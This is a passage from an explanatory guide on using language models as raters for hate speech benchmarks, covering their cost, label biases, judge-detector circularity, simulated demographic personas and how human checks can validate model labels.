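| Manhattan distance between predicted and actual shares | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Repeated labels that contradicted the first | 9% | 8% | 10% |

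Next to the table, the evaluator should link to the dataset's documentation and state whether the intervals treat both posts and raters as samples. Publishing the detector's score for every post alongside the individual labels would let a platform with different users or a different threshold recalculate the results.

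## Using language models in place of human raters

Collecting labels from enough people in enough groups is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly let a language model supply the gold labels. They do this in three ways:

- One model acts as judge and labels every post.
- A model labels posts in the role of a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman in her twenties, and the evaluator treats the result as a stand-in for that group's labels.
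- A model labels everything, and people label a sample to check how often they agree with it.

A language model's labels depend on the text it learned from, the safety training its developer gave it and the wording of the prompt, so it isn't obvious whose judgments they reflect. The only way to find out is to compare them with labels from people.

### What model labels save

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* makes a good case for model raters, at least for labelling training data. The researchers trained four detectors to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from either people or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They tested every version on about 1,000 comments with human gold labels.

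| Training labels | Cost | Macro F1 across the four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people, one per comment | $316 | 0.73–0.74 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.72–0.76 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.72–0.77 |

With the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four detectors beat the versions trained on human labels. The $316 figure somewhat overstates the saving because it divides the cost of the human labels evenly among all the comments, although people read each training comment once and each test comment three or six times. Dividing the cost evenly among the labels instead gives less than $200 for the human training labels, which is still about seven times the cost of the larger GPT-5.2 set.

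Using language models as raters also spares people from reading abuse. The six human raters in this study gave about 8,150 labels, 3,800 of them for training, so using GPT-5.2 for the training labels would have nearly halved their reading.

Models are also more consistent than people, who often contradict themselves. A model with its randomness turned off will usually repeat its answer. But a small change to the prompt can change the labels a lot. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 a single question about hostility, it labelled 30% of the comments hostile. When they first asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the share fell to 22%. With the single question, the model had tended to flag any comment that combined immigration words with a negative tone.

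GPT-5.2's labels were much less suitable for testing detectors. When people labelled a sample of the same comments, they confirmed only 61% of its hostile labels. A detector can learn well from labels with scattered errors, because thousands of correct examples outweigh them, but in a test set each wrong label penalises a detector that gets the comment right.

Systematic errors in model labels are also a problem for training. Every model setup the researchers tried flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Detectors trained on model labels were also more confident in their mistakes. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels, so human review of uncertain cases would catch fewer of them. The researchers conclude that people are still essential for the gold labels.

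### One model as judge

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to produce the gold labels. HateBench, published in 2025, tests whether detectors recognise hateful text written by language models. Becker and colleagues wanted to repeat it with newer models but couldn't label the 16,524 new texts by hand. To test GPT-5-mini as a judge, they also ran it on the 7,838 texts of the original dataset, which already had human labels.

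The language model judge gave the same label as people to 86.4% of the original texts. It erred more often toward hate, changing 748 labels from non-hate to hate and 270 from hate to non-hate. It marked another 48 texts as not applicable. The share of texts labeled hateful rose from about 46% to 52%.

The judge had an F1 of 0.865 against the human labels. F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as the reference, so a detector that reproduced the human labels perfectly would also score 0.865 against the judge. The best detector in the replication scored 0.844 against the human labels, and the runners-up scored 0.838. A judge that makes this many errors can't reliably rank detectors whose scores differ by only 0.006.

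The errors also depended on whom the text was about. The judge's F1 was 0.754 for texts about Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people, but 0.959 for Christians and 0.955 for Mormons. F1 rises with the share of hateful texts, which might explain part of the difference. That share ranged from 38% to 53% across groups in the new dataset, and a range like that would only move the judge's F1 between about 0.83 and 0.88 if its error rates were the same for every group. If the original human labels were about equally good for each group, an evaluation based on the judge's labels would be least trustworthy for some of the groups that detectors have served worst.

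More capable models have their own leanings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the same ten questions about social media comments that Kennedy and colleagues had asked crowd workers. Like Kennedy and colleagues, they then placed comments, questions and raters on one scale. The models' scores put the comments in much the same order as people's scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

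But the models had a higher threshold than people for saying that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. In a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on an index of general ability also tended to have a higher threshold for hate, with a correlation of 0.52. Such a model could rank posts well and still draw the line between hateful and harmless in a different place than people would, which would change the yes-or-no gold labels of posts near the line.

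These results don't necessarily conflict with GPT-5-mini's tendency to over-flag. The models in the second study called comments "hate speech" more readily than they agreed that the comments dehumanised anyone, and Becker and colleagues asked only about hate. Developers have released newer models since both studies, so an evaluator can't assume that a current model errs in either direction.

### When the judge and the detector share mistakes

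Suppose a language model judge mislabels 10 of 100 posts. Detector X makes the same 10 mistakes, while detector Y makes 5 mistakes on other posts. Y scores 95% against the correct labels and X scores 90%, but X scores 100% against the judge's labels and Y scores 85%. Critics of Perspective warned about this circularity, which is most likely when the judge and the detector come from the same developer or learned from similar data.

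In the HateBench replication, a language model's labels may have favored a detector from the same company. On the original texts, which humans had labelled, the top detector was TweetHate, an academic model. On the new texts, which GPT-5-mini had labelled, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation came first on every measure. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI made both the labeller and the detector. But the texts changed along with the labels, so Omni-Moderation might simply be better at classifying the new ones. The researchers could separate the two explanations by rescoring every detector on the original texts with GPT-5-mini's labels, which they already have.

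Using a judge from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models came from eight developers and agreed strongly about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. Yet a higher rating on the question's five answer options didn't reliably mean a more violent comment. Models can agree because they share a tendency that people don't have, so agreement among different models can't replace a comparison with human labels.

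### How far to trust the Ghost Annotator

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, tried to measure which people a model most resembles. They tested four small models from Meta and Alibaba on four datasets and compared them with raters from the 21-country survey by Davani and colleagues. The measure works like this:

1. For each label a person gave, calculate how badly the model's probabilities fit it.
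2. Reduce each person's misfit scores to three numbers, the quartiles, below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the scores fall.
3. Do the same for the model, using only texts on which its label matched nobody's. These three numbers are the "ghost annotator".
4. Compare the ghost's three numbers with each person's, using cosine similarity, and rank all the raters by closeness.
5. For each group, report the share of members who fall in the closest quarter of raters.

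The misfit score in the first step, where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer, is:

misfit = [(1 − p(person's label))² + the sum of p² over all other labels] ÷ number of labels

On a five-point scale, a model that assigns 90% probability to the person's label and 10% to one other label has a misfit of 0.004. If those probabilities are swapped, the misfit is 0.324.

If group made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall in the closest quarter. When the ghost came from any of the three other datasets, the figure was highest for women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania, at 28% to 29%, and lowest for men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa, at 21% to 22%. The four models gave almost identical results. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that sub-Saharan African views are under-represented in the text all such models learn from.

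The evidence that the two groups differ is weak. They have 133 and 169 members and are the highest and lowest of ten groups. Even if closeness were unrelated to group, the highest of ten groups this size would average about 30% and the lowest about 20%. The researchers tested their similarity scores against random ones, but that doesn't test whether the groups differ.

The matching results from four models also don't independently confirm one another. One published share for the women in Oceania is 28.76%, which is impossible for 133 people but equals 153 out of 532, or four times 133. Other shares for these three datasets also fit a fourfold count. The researchers seem to have entered each person four times, once per model, and compared every ghost with the same pool. On the fourth dataset, where the ghost and the raters' numbers came from the same comments, the shares fit counting each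 person once, and the matching results largely disappeared. Men in sub-Saharan Africa were furthest from two of the four models, and women in Oceania were closest to only one.

It also isn't clear that people close to the ghost agree with the model. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the scores, so a person with misfit scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 counts as identical to one with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, though the model fits the second person's labels half as well. The ghost's numbers also come only from texts where the model's label matched nobody's, so a person whose labels often differ from the model's could be closer to the ghost than a person whose labels usually match.

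A direct comparison, like Lee and colleagues' count of how often GPT-4 matched each country's labels, is easier to interpret. Models may well match the judgments of sub-Saharan African raters poorly, but the Ghost Annotator doesn't establish that they do.

### Telling a model who to be

If a judge leans towards some people's views, an evaluator might try to correct this by giving it a persona. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, assigned models a gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, along with "the cultural and personal background of someone with these demographics". The models then labelled English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not.

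Personas mostly made little difference to accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by one point in each language, GPT-4o's rose by two points in Spanish, and Llama 3.3's fell by six points in Spanish. With fewer than 400 tweets per language, one point is only three or four tweets. The test also combined the models' answers by majority vote, so it couldn't show whether any one persona matched the people it was meant to represent.

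Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. They took about 136,000 labels by 8,472 American crowd workers from Kennedy and colleagues' dataset. For each label, they gave a model called Solar the rater's traits and asked it to label the same post. They then checked, for 1,950 combinations of a rater's trait and a targeted group, whether people with the trait labelled posts about that group differently from everyone else.

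Human raters differed significantly in 900 of the combinations, but the model's personas differed significantly in only 65. Both datasets had the same number of labels, so sample size can't explain the gap. Most of the variation between groups was missing from the personas' labels.

The differences that remained were often the wrong ones. Giorgi and colleagues measured the direction and strength of each as:

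intensity = (times the group saw more hate − times it saw less) ÷ all disagreements with other raters

If a group disagrees with others 100 times and sees more hate in 80 of those cases, its intensity is 0.6. In the 36 combinations where both people and personas showed a significant difference, the correlation between their intensities was −0.105. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.2, so a close match is very unlikely. Real and simulated men both saw more hate than others in posts about gay people, but there were few such similarities. Another 29 differences appeared among the personas but were not significant among people. For example, simulated Christians saw much less hate than the other personas in posts about bisexual people.

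Solar is a small model from 2023, and without a persona its labels matched the human labels on only 66% of posts. The three other small models gave similar results. A more capable model might imitate groups better, but an evaluator would have to show that for the groups and posts in question.

Some researchers count any effect of a persona as a fault. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label 5,000 Bangla comments, changing only the identity in the prompt. Switching between "female" and "not female" changed 0.86% of one Qwen model's labels, while switching between "journalist" and "not journalist" changed 31.45% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Hasan and colleagues call these changes bias, which is right if the labels are supposed to apply a rule. But someone using personas to represent different groups would want the labels to vary with the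 persona, as long as they varied the way those groups' own labels do.

No model met the study's standard for a "human-like" rater, a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.85 with the gold labels, but most human raters of hate speech would fail it too. The models, which predate 2026, also had to choose among six overlapping labels, and the gold labels came from three graduate students. More usefully, the study found that the models' written reasons closely resembled people's even when their labels were wrong, so a convincing explanation is no evidence that a label is correct.

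In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test of many groups' views without hiring raters. They took prompts from DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, and added machine-written ones. They then gave three models demographic profiles and asked how unsafe each prompt was. Hate speech was one of 14 topics. GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.36 with profiles aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 with profiles over 40.

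The study can't show whether real people differ in this way, because it has no human ratings of the prompts. The ratings in DICES concern a chatbot's replies, which Naseem and colleagues left out. They treat low sensitivity to demographics as a success, so a model that ignored the profile would get the best possible result. Their figures are also unreliable. They report GPT-4o's sensitivity as both 0.119 and 0.092, but their formula gives about 0.0025 for the age gap, the largest gap they list for that model.

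Even an accurate persona would lose information. If 60% of a group would call a post hateful, a persona that gives the group's most likely answer will label it hateful every time, so the evaluator won't see that the group is divided. Mohammadi and colleagues also warn that personas oversimplify people and can reinforce stereotypes. Systems that predict individual raters' labels from their past ones at least start from those raters' own judgments.

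### A human check that would justify the switch

Having people check a sample of a model's labels helps only if they work independently. In *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a Persian hate speech benchmark labelled by Google's Gemini, the human checkers couldn't see Gemini's labels or each other's, and their instructions forbade them to use AI tools. The ban on AI tools matters because if a checker pastes posts into a chatbot, the check only compares one model with another.

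The choice of sample also matters. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) used GPT-5 to find posts that probably did or didn't contain each of six kinds of hostility. Two trained people labelled these posts without seeing GPT-5's answers, reaching an average kappa of 0.643, and the researchers used the labels to test models for labelling the rest. But they dropped posts on which the two people couldn't resolve their disagreement, and found extra hostile posts among those GPT-5 had already flagged. The sample therefore has too few hard cases and too few of the hostile posts that GPT-5 misses, so it would overstate the accuracy of a model similar to GPT-5.

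Once there is a good sample, the evaluator needs a standard for passing. High accuracy against a majority vote is a poor one, because individual people don't match the majority perfectly either. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, instead test whether a model can take one person's place on a panel:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the posts, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's.
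3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed one.
4. Repeat many times. The model passes if the mixed panel's disagreement is less than 10% higher than the human panel's in at least 95% of the repeats.

The German TikTok raters had an alpha of 0.43 on most of the test comments, or a disagreement of 0.57. A mixed panel could therefore have a disagreement of up to 0.627, or an alpha as low as 0.373, and still pass. About 100 posts are often enough for this test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 varied datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The result depended mostly on the dataset, so a pass on one task is weak evidence of a pass on another.

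The test checks only whether the model preserves what raters have in common. A model that always gives the majority's answer will usually raise agreement and pass, even if it never reflects a minority's view. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the test separately for each group when group differences matter. They also advise against using it where human agreement is below 0.2. That rules out most questions about reclaimed slurs, on which raters in the IYKYK study agreed little more than they would by chance. Model moderators also handle these questions badly.

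For a hate speech benchmark, an evaluator could have three members of each of five groups label 100 posts. At DIVE's rate of 45 cents a label, the 1,500 labels would cost $675. As in a dialect audit, the sample should include extra hateful posts and some that the model labelled harmless. It also needs enough posts about each targeted group to compare error rates. Becker and colleagues checked 900 of their new texts by hand, but these covered 34 identities. That left about 26 texts for each, too few to tell whether the judge was still worse for Asian or Black people.

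If the language model fails for one group, people from that group should label the posts that concern them. If the model makes small errors overall, the evaluator can use human labels to correct the score. Suppose a detector agrees with the model on 90% of 10,000 posts. On a random 500 of those posts that people also labelled, the detector agrees with the model on 91% and with the people on 84%. Using the model's labels raises the detector's score by about 7 points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 83%.

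The evaluator has to repeat the check whenever the model or prompt changes, since even splitting one question into two changed many of GPT-5.2's labels in the TikTok study.
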